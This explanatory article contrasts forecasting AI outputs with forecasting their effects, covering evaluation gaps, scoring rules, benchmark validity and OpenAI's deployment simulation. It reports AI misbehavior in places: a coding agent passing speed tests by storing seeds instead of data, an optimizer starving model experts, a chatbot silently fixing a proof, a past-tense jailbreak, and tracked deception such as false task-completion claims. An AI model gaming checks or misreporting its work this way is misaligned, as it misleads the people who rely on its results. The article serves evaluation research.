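# Predicting an AI system's outputs versus predicting its effects in open environments

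## What counts as an output and what counts as an effect

An AI system's outputs are what it produces, such as a text, a label, or a command to another program. Its effects are any changes those outputs cause outside the system, such as a customer getting a refund, a driver taking another road, or a price going up. Developers can predict outputs fairly well because they can run the system on many test cases and count what comes out. Effects are harder to predict because they also depend on the people and programs that receive the outputs, which developers can rarely test beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the resulting problem that test scores before release are an unreliable guide to how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

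People who decide whether to release a system usually have evidence about its outputs, but the decision depends on its effects. Judging how well that evidence predicts effects requires some definitions.

### Models, agents and environments

An AI model is a program, usually built by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists from 13 countries discussed, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the software around an agent's model (the prompts, memory, tools, credentials and retry rules) the harness. The same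 output can have different effects depending on the harness. If a model writes "refund approved" in a chat window, it has only produced text, but the same words can trigger a payment if the harness passes them to a payment service.

An output is what the system produces at one step. An agent takes many steps and receives an observation after each, such as a search result, an error message or a customer's reply. The sequence of outputs and observations is its trajectory. One run can contain thousands of actions, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out, so the link between the task and its outcome is much less direct than when a model gives a single answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that one correct output proves nothing about an agent, and that testers have to check whether it behaved correctly over time.

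An effect is a change in the world that would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without the system. If an agent approves a refund that a human clerk would also have approved, the approval is an output but has no effect on the shop's losses.

Developers draw their test cases from a mix of inputs, such as last year's customer requests, called the test distribution. They then often deploy the system in an open environment, a setting whose relevant conditions nobody can list beforehand and whose people and systems may respond to the AI. A marketplace is open in this sense, unlike a chessboard. Zhu and Cai warn against judging openness by appearances, because a generated landscape can look endless yet run inside a simulator that the experimenter can reset, while one short call to a bank's software affects a live account.

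Any test or proof relies on an environment model, which stands in for the real world. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that in an open, changing world, no procedure before release can generally establish that the environment model includes every condition that will matter. In one of their examples, a program for graphics chips passes its tests and runs correctly for customers, then crashes without any change to its code when a driver update reduces the available memory.

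In a closed loop, a system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions, describes a loop in which acting changes the environment, and the feedback revises later decisions and sometimes the model itself. Despite the name, closed loops are common in open environments.

### From input to effect

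The path from an input to an effect has a compact form. Let x stand for an input, y for an output, w for the state of the world at the time, and e for some event of interest, such as the loss of $40. Then

P(e) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x) × P(y | x) × P(e | x, y, w)

where the sums run over all inputs and outputs. P(x) is how often each input arrives. P(y | x) is how often the system answers that input with that output. P(e | x, y, w) is how likely the event becomes once the output has gone out into the world as it then stands. To get an effect in the sense defined above, the forecaster works out P(e) twice, once with the system and once with whatever would do the job in its absence, and subtracts.

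An ordinary test estimates P(y | x) only for the kinds of input it contains, and it uses the test distribution in place of P(x). It either leaves out P(e | x, y, w) or relies on the tester's assumption about it, for instance that every wrong approval costs the same amount. Some agent tests also check the final state of a simulated shop or website. These tests include P(e | x, y, w), but it describes how the simulation responds, not how the real environment would.

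Zhu and Cai find that existing evaluations measure one of two endpoints: whether the model picked a plausible action, or whether the task ended in the required state. Evaluations seldom check the chain of conditions between these endpoints: the person asking must have the authority to ask, each action must be permissible under current conditions, the environment must carry it out as assumed, and someone must observe the side effects as well as the result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes handling the third condition with a separate component, a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the safety requirement. The Singapore agenda puts outputs and effects in separate research areas. The area on effects covers consequences for society, which the agenda warns are "diffuse and systemic".

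For an agent, the formula has to cover a whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product with two factors for each step: the probability of the agent's next output given everything so far, and the probability of the next observation given everything so far and that output. The agent determines the first factor and the environment determines the second, so a developer with perfect knowledge of the agent would still know only half of the factors. In a closed loop, P(x) also depends partly on what the system has been doing, so it can't be looked up in last year's records.

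### A refund agent

An invented example shows how much the other factors can matter. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 100,000 requests a month and decides them all correctly, except that it approves any request containing a certain wording. The customers who use that wording are owed nothing. It appears in 0.1% of requests, so the agent makes 100 wrong approvals a month. At $40 each, the shop loses $4,000 a month.

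Then a customer notices and posts the wording on a forum, and its share rises to 5%. The agent now makes 5,000 wrong approvals and the shop loses $200,000, fifty times as much as before. The agent still answers every input the same way, so if the developer ran the original test again, the score would be the same.

More testing might have caught the fault. A random sample of 1,000 requests from the ordinary mix would miss the wording about 37% of the time, and a larger sample would very probably find it. But the larger sample would also yield an error rate of about 0.1%, which was accurate for the month of the test but no longer useful after the wording had spread. The shop needed a forecast of its customers' behavior, which would have to account for the agent's responses because people pass a phrase around when it works.

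So far we have fixed the third factor by assuming that every wrong approval costs $40. If the shop's fraud team recovers half of the money, the loss falls to $100,000 with no change in the agent's outputs. Or suppose the clerks the agent replaced used to fall for the same wording one time in four. The agent's effect is then $150,000 rather than $200,000. This holds only if customers would have shared the trick anyway, which is doubtful if it usually failed.

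Real agents make errors of this general kind. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists cases in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which evaluators found by reading the agents' logs. Krentsel and colleagues add a difficulty that no formula removes. A company may not realize that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. Before then, nobody would have listed such a refund among the events to forecast, even though it was the one that most needed a forecast.

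### Knowing the result without the moves

An AI system's effects are sometimes easier to predict than its outputs. Chess is the standard example of how this can happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, observes in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move, and that his guess would be the same if an ordinary grandmaster were playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player can still be tested, because it leads him to assign more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict before the drive that they will arrive. To do this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can plan the drive and find the way.

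A system's effects can be predictable even when its outputs are not, and this can be true of systems with little intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can forecast tonight's room temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on who is in the room.

A weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the necessary qualification "without machine aid", since a person with a copy of the program can run it and read off the move. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the argument a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could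 make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can still beat chance, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article by Yudkowsky for the same Arbital site, uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting outputs from predicting effects. In a position where Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer with no idea which it will play can give each a probability of 5%, and over many such positions those probabilities will be well calibrated. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat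 RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. In the formula, P(y | x) is the same for both machines but P(e | x, y, w) differs, because the state of the world includes what kind of player will make the remaining moves.

Effects are easier to forecast in chess because the rules fix what each move does and what counts as a win, and the program can do nothing except move. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might play but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside chess, the goal may be vague. Yampolskiy gives the example "make the world better" and adds that most paths to any desirable state are undesirable, usually because of side effects. A passenger can correctly predict that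 a friend will drive them to the airport without knowing whether the friend will run a red light on the way. Knowing a system's goals and ability helps forecast its intended effects, but a safety forecast is mostly about the unintended ones.

### Knowing the outputs without the result

The opposite failure can result from simple multiplication. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, listed on Amazon for more than $1 million. He describes this in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post kept in the AI Incident Database. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011) explains that two sellers were using programs that adjusted their prices to each other. The seller profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged 127% of profnath's.

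Each full round of adjustments multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. At that rate, a price doubles roughly every three rounds, and a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, when profnath noticed.

Either seller could have stated their own program's output for any input with complete certainty. Both programs worked correctly, so a test on a thousand sample prices would have found no errors. Profnath's rule was even sensible, since against a competitor with a fixed price it would only have kept the book slightly cheaper. The runaway price came from the two rules interacting, and anyone who knew both could have predicted it with a pocket calculator. Each seller lacked one fact about the environment, which was that the other price also came from a program that responded to theirs.

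### Forecasting success instead of behaviour

A forecaster who cannot predict a system's outputs and has no good model of the world may still be able to predict whether things will go well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes making this the target and calls it a validity indicator, meaning a measurable result of a system, a task and a user together, such as correctness, safety or response time. A system's full behaviour is often the wrong thing to predict. People who ask a program for a marketing speech want some surprise in the wording, and need to know in advance only that the speech will follow the outline, offend nobody and sell the product.

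The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars. All six have the same average success, 62.5%, over the same mix of roads and weather. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple curve with that one variable predicts them well. System B's failures can be predicted from fog in the same way. Predicting the failures of C and D takes both variables, and for E and F even both together are of little use in any simple formula. A passenger about to leave for the mountains can therefore use a map to help judge the risk of failure if the car runs on A, but has little to go on beyond the 62.5% average if it runs on F.

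That average is also specific to one mix of journeys, as the refund agent's 0.1% was. The owner of A can raise its success rate above 62.5% by keeping it off winding roads, or work out how far the rate will fall if more journeys include them, while the owner of F can do neither. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which success is predictably high.

Unpredictability is defined as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a chosen family can reach within a given budget of data and computing. The error can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. When the outcome depends on chance, even the best forecaster may be unable to reach 0. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best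 forecast is 0.7 on every toss, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Unpredictability also depends on which predictors are allowed, so system C is hard to predict with one variable and easy with two.

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable on this definition, so the paper recommends trading predictability off against success rather than pursuing it alone. The paper's other difficult case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Its outputs are obvious in advance, but predicting which of them will be wrong requires solving the original classification problem.

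The paper reports encouraging results. In the Animal AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents navigate small arenas to reach a reward, predicting each attempt from the overall success rate gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and combining the agent's identity with the reward's size, distance and position lowered it to 0.154. In a 2022 experiment with four GPT-3 models, a small separate predictor estimated the chance of success on data-formatting tasks before the models ran. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% of all tasks to 69.2% of those that remained. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, but it is available only after running the model.

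A predictor of this kind predicts the verdict directly from the input, whereas *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes modelling the step from output to outcome separately. Direct prediction avoids the work of building a world model, but it needs past cases with known results. It also learns the last two factors of the formula as a single quantity, which reflects the world as it was when those cases were recorded. If its training records included the faulty wording, the predictor could flag the refund agent's bad approvals in both the cheap month and the expensive one, but it could not predict that 5% of customers would start to use the phrase.

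The results for individual tasks also come from work that someone could mark right or wrong almost immediately. The paper's list of uses is far more ambitious. It includes the sales that follow a marketing speech, the hours a software firm saves over six months with an AI assistant, and a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. On dependence, the paper cites only descriptive work.

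## Writing a forecast of effects that can be checked

Suppose the developer of the refund agent tells the shop that "abuse should stay low". Nobody could show this forecast to be wrong, because if the shop lost $200,000 in a month, the developer could say that a forum post caused the loss, or that the amount was low for a shop of that size. To make a forecast that others can check, the developer has to specify six things before the results come in: the outcome, the people or systems affected, the period, the comparison, the probability or range, and the scoring rule.

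### The parts of an effect forecast

The outcome should be defined so that two people would measure it the same way. "Abuse", for example, could mean the number of false claims, the money paid on them, or the money still missing after the fraud team has finished its work.

The forecaster then has to say whose outcome is being predicted, because one system can help some people and harm others. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose vendor reports high test scores and 32% faster work. On the paper's scale, the assistant's benefit is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. The forecaster also has to state the period, since the refund agent's losses in one month did not predict its losses in the next.

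The comparison is the hardest part, since nobody observes what would have happened without the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj define an AI system's benefit to a person as the change in what that person can do, measured from either their ability before ever using the system or their ability today with the system switched off. Say a programmer finished ten tasks a week before getting an assistant, and a year later finishes twelve with it and six without it. The gain is six tasks a week compared with working unassisted today, but two compared with the year before. The difference is four tasks a week that the programmer used to manage alone.

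The refund agent raises the same difficulty. Its effect in the bad month was $150,000 in extra losses, compared with clerks deciding the same requests. But if the wording spread only because it worked on the agent, clerks in a world without the agent would have lost about $1,000, and the effect was $199,000.

A checkable forecast gives a probability or range instead of a word like "low", and it names the scoring rule in advance, which fixes how much a miss will count. A good rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Two common choices are the Brier score for probabilities and the interval score for ranges, and lower is better on both. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty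 if the result falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range.

Here is the developer's remark beside a complete forecast for the same agent.

| | Vague forecast | Complete forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Abuse" | Money paid on refunds the shop did not owe, before any recovery |
| Affected | Not stated | The shop, over all of its roughly 100,000 requests a month |
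| Period | Not stated | January 1 to March 31, 2027 |
| Comparison | Not stated | Clerks deciding the same requests. Each month clerks decide a random 5,000 without seeing the agent's decisions, auditors check both sets, and the shop multiplies the difference by 20 |
| Probability or range | "Should stay low" | An 80% chance that the agent costs the shop between $0 and $40,000 more than clerks would, and a 5% chance that it costs over $100,000 more |
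| Scoring rule | Not stated | Interval score for the range and Brier score for the 5%, both calculated on April 15 |

In an ordinary quarter, the agent would wrongly pay out $12,000 and clerks $3,000. The $9,000 difference falls inside the range, so the score is the range's width, 40,000. If the wording spread in March, the difference would be about $156,000, which is $116,000 outside the range, and the score would be 1.2 million. A cautious forecaster who gave a range of $0 to $200,000 would score 200,000 either way. If these are the only two possibilities, the narrow range is the better choice only if the forecaster thinks the chance of the wording spreading is below about 14%. To choose a range, the developer therefore has to consider how customers will behave, which "abuse should stay low" did not require.

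This forecast uses the first of the two comparisons because the shop can measure it. The forecast will understate the agent's effect if the agent causes the wording to spread, and the developer should say so beforehand.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that organizations register a similar plan before deployment, covering the setting, outcomes, expected mechanisms, comparison, timeline and subgroups. This would stop anyone from switching to a more flattering measure afterwards. Their plan includes no probabilities or scoring rule, so readers could learn what happened but not who had predicted it.

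### The requirement gap and the model gap

A complete forecast can still be about the wrong outcome. For example, an agent that refused every refund would do very well on the outcome in the table, because it would never pay a false claim, but the shop would soon lose its customers.

Krentsel and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a requirement gap, meaning that the written requirements differ from what the people responsible want. They also describe a model gap, in which the environment model differs from the world. They study AI agents that write software by revising a program until an evaluator, such as a set of tests, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against the written requirements under the environment model. Its only information about what people want and about the world comes from those requirements and that model.

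Requirements often go unstated because they seem too obvious to write down. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a data store with a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The first version that worked at all used the full 8 gigabytes while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. Nobody had told the agents to leave room for anything else. Once the specification required headroom, they left about 15%.

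In another case from the same project, agents were building key-value stores, programs that save a value under a key and return it on request. Liu and colleagues had picked this kind of program partly because its correctness check is simple (reading a key must return the last value written to it). They expected this to leave agents no room for fake improvements. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed every correctness test. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that the program had stopped storing the values.

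The speed test generated each value by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the test read it. In one of the paper's sample specifications, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would take up 4. The whole workload fitted in memory, and the answers were exactly correct. The store would have been useless for a real customer's data, which follows no formula.

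Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which the researchers say they did not think to specify ("certainly we didn't!"). The test also used predictable values, whereas real ones are arbitrary. If the requirements had included this rule but the test had kept its formula, the same program would have passed, because its recalculated values would still have matched the expected ones. If the test had used random values, the program would have failed, but the requirements would still have been incomplete. If neither the requirements nor the tests mentioned crashes, an agent might next have produced a store that loses everything in a crash.

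In another of their cases, a requirement gap alone caused the failure. An optimizer had to spread work evenly among the "experts", or specialized parts, of a large AI model. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. A more realistic test environment would not have prevented this, because the objective did not require every expert to receive work.

Whether a shortcut counts as cheating also depends on the model gap. One of Liu and colleagues' stores ran faster because it used each key directly as a storage position, which worked only because the test keys were closely packed whole numbers. They suggest scrambling the keys to prevent this, but if the real keys will also be closely packed, they would write that into the specification and accept the shortcut as good engineering.

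### Whether the gaps can be closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed in an open, changing world. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behavior that the responsible people would accept. Those people can't fully specify this in advance, because they recognize bad behavior more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, and they change their minds once they see a system at work. A program trained on their past judgments would not show what they would accept in new cases, since two such programs can give the same answers on every past case and different answers on the next. Listing every situation for people to judge would require a complete description of the world, and the lack of one is the other gap.

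A claim about the model gap concerns whatever the model leaves out, so no reasoning inside the model can establish it. A larger model has the same problem. Testing in the world doesn't rely on the model, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet.

If this argument is right, forecasts of effects can't be certain, but they don't need to be. An 80% range already allows a 20% chance that the outcome will fall outside it because of something the forecaster got wrong or never thought of. It is hard to know whether 20% is enough. The best guide is how often earlier forecasts of the same kind missed, which is one reason to score them.

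The paper also names exceptions. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If the only requirement is the right sum (modulo 256) under fixed rules of logic, both gaps can close. They reopen when the question includes the chip's speed, power use or behavior in the heat. Rewriting an existing program to run faster is a partial exception, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Even then, the new program's handling of a 4-megabyte value remains unchecked if no test stores one.

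Formal mathematics is their clearest case. When a computer checks a proof, the relevant world is the formal system, so the model gap can effectively disappear. They grant that a requirement gap remains if someone translates the conjecture into the wrong formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a gap can remain even when the statement is right. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write that proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so. Lean accepted the corrected proof, so anyone who took this as a check of the original would have been misled.

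Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. The Lean code does establish the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. A requirement gap remains only for people who wanted to know whether the written argument works, because they still have to check it.

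So the exceptions hold, but only narrowly, and they are all claims about outputs: a sum, a proof, and a program that behaves like its predecessor. A forecast of a shop's losses from refunds is not an exception, because no formal interface limits what the shop's customers might do.

### Construct validity

Most evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. A forecaster who uses a score has to consider its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. For example, the benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and it counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored one. The score could be poor evidence of reasoning if the word problems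 don't represent that reasoning well, or if exact matching misjudges answers.

Researchers can check a test's validity by asking whether its tasks cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, whether they resemble real settings, and whether its scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing and differ from those from tests of other things. For an effect forecast, the most useful check is whether scores predict the later outcome. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) separates this from a benchmark's internal quality, since correcting wrong answers in a dataset does not show that its scores predict anything outside it. Another check in the paper is whether a specialized score adds information beyond a model's general ability.

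Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still predict outcomes well, but its users can't tell whether it does.

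Mondal and Bhardwaj collected cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which benchmarks misled people. Their table lists 28 cases, but its caption gives the number as 24 and the text elsewhere gives it as 25. They give no rule for choosing the cases, and the caption describes systems that scored well and then failed on what mattered, so the collection can show how benchmarks fail but not how often.

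They sort the failures into three patterns, which match the first three parts of a forecast:

- **Wrong outcome ("proxy displacement").** A US health algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.
- **Wrong period ("temporal collapse").** Students complete more assignments with AI help, while teachers worry that the gains do not carry over to work without it.
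- **Wrong people ("distributional concealment").** Average gains from personalized learning software can hide the fact that weaker students benefit much less.

The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. The health algorithm's figures come from a study of patients, but in one education case, the claim that AI summaries probably weaken learning is only an inference from research on memory.

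Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give three reasons for what they call the evaluation gap. Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, for instance because models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good scores do not reliably predict behavior in use. And testers cannot anticipate every failure: putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training. (Krentsel and colleagues use "evaluation gap" more narrowly, for tests that miss a violation of the written requirements under conditions the environment model already covers.)

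On the second point, the report describes an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In a separate medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Both studies counted bad answers rather than effects on the people who received them, so they show that benchmarks can fail even at predicting outputs.

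### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest, such as a test score used in place of losses. The case for using one is largely practical. The forecast in the table takes more than three months to score, whereas a developer can run a thousand recorded requests through a new version of the agent in an afternoon and repeat the test after every change. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that because nobody can test a system under every condition, a benchmark is valuable if it captures enough of the real setting to predict performance there. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept much of this. They want to keep benchmarks for low-stakes tracking and quick development, and they propose measures that are easy to collect, which researchers would first validate against real outcomes, as medical researchers do with biomarkers.

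Proxies are less repeatable than they could be, and better reporting could fix much of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

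Validation is the harder requirement, and a forecast of effects has to be validated against actual effects. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had ten models hold 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and an AI judge scored the models' behavior. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behavior in 53.1%. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This agreement is good evidence that the judge can recognize the behavior, but it does not show that a better score leaves anyone better off, because no real person took part in the conversations.

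The shop could validate its own test by comparing the scores of earlier versions of the agent with the losses that followed each release. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) suggests a similar check for ranking agents, which is to see whether their order on the test matches their order on new cases. It warns that if the new cases are just a random part of the same benchmark, "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". The shop would need losses from later months, including some in which customers had changed what they wrote. If the scores still tracked the losses, it could reasonably use the test to choose between new versions. It should still audit a sample of real refunds, because even a validated test would have missed the month when the wording spread if nothing like it had happened before.

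## Forecasting outputs from tests and from past use

An output forecast predicts how often a system will produce a given kind of output, such as a wrong refund approval. It involves only the first two factors in the formula for effects, which are how often each input arrives and how the system answers it. Developers estimate both by sampling from test cases they have written or from records of past use. Sampling works well for common outputs but badly for very rare ones, and it can mislead for outputs of any frequency if the system behaves differently in the test than in use.

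### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can work out how high p would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

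If the shop's refund agent handles 1,000 test requests without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%. At 100,000 requests a month and $40 per wrong approval, losses could still reach $12,000 a month at that rate. If the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the agent seemed before the test. If the tester sees one failure instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

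The trials have to be independent. If a tester fills in each of 50 request templates 20 ways, but the agent treats every version of a template alike, the 1,000 cases count as only 50 trials and the bound is about 6%. For an agent that takes many steps, one whole run counts as one trial, because an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Ruling out rare failures takes very large samples. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in every 10 million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Yet the chance that the failure doesn't appear in a random sample of 1 million conversations is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing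 it at least once.

A developer who suspects where the failures are can improve the odds of finding them by sampling those conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future extension of their method. Suppose the one-in-10-million failure happens only in conversations about weapons, which make up 1% of the total, so the failure rate among them is one in 100,000. If the developer draws half of the million conversations from this group, the expected number of failures is five, and the chance of missing them all falls from 90% to under 1%. To recover the overall rate, the developer counts each failure in the group as 0.02 of a failure, because the group's share of the sample is 50 times its share of the total. But if the suspicion is wrong and the failures happen elsewhere, the chance of missing them all rises to about 95%.

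### Extrapolating to rarer outputs

A trial can yield more than a pass or a fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once also has some probability of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. A developer can calculate this probability for a specific harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the text is too unlikely to appear in repeated trials.

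Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. In an invented example, a test uses 1,000 queries. About one in 100 has an elicitation probability (the chance of producing the harmful text) of 10⁻⁹ or more, and the worst reaches 10⁻⁶. An ordinary test would almost certainly record no failures. Between those two levels, the queries become ten times rarer and the size of the exponent falls from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in rarity, it will be 4 for the worst query in 10,000, about 2.7 for the worst in 100,000 and about 1.8 for the worst in a million. That last query would produce the harmful text about 1.7% of the time.

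The developer gives each query the score −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. The developer then plots the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score, fits a straight line through the highest scores, and extends the line to the number of queries expected after release. The straight-line fit is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviors such as help with dangerous chemistry for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

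The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contained, and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. The refund agent breaks the second assumption. It approves nearly every request that contains the faulty wording, while other undeserving requests might never come close to approval. A sample that missed the wording could still produce a straight line, with no sign that a small group of requests lay far above it. Extrapolation is therefore better suited to failures that become gradually more likely across queries than to a single hidden trigger.

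### Replaying past conversations

All of these calculations depend on which inputs the developer samples. Hand-written tests over-represent the problems that their authors thought of, and so do collections of prompts that caused trouble before. OpenAI's alternative, published in June 2026, is deployment simulation, which takes its inputs from conversations that people had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

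1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze a grader for each, which is a fixed set of instructions that another model uses to label replies.
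5. Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast for that behavior after release.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Freezing the graders prevents the developer from redefining a behavior after seeing the results, but it does not make the graders accurate. A grader that misses half of all cases will do so both before and after release, so the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are half the true rate.

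The team applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their conversations. It excluded business customers, programmers using the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of the models' use.

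The results for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it on April 20 with forecasts from an improved version of the method. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The high correlation is limited evidence of accuracy. Some categories were hundreds of times more common than others, so a method that only separated common behaviors from rare ones would also score well. The correlation also isn't affected if every forecast is wrong by the same factor, so it would be 1 even if every forecast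 were exactly half the true rate.

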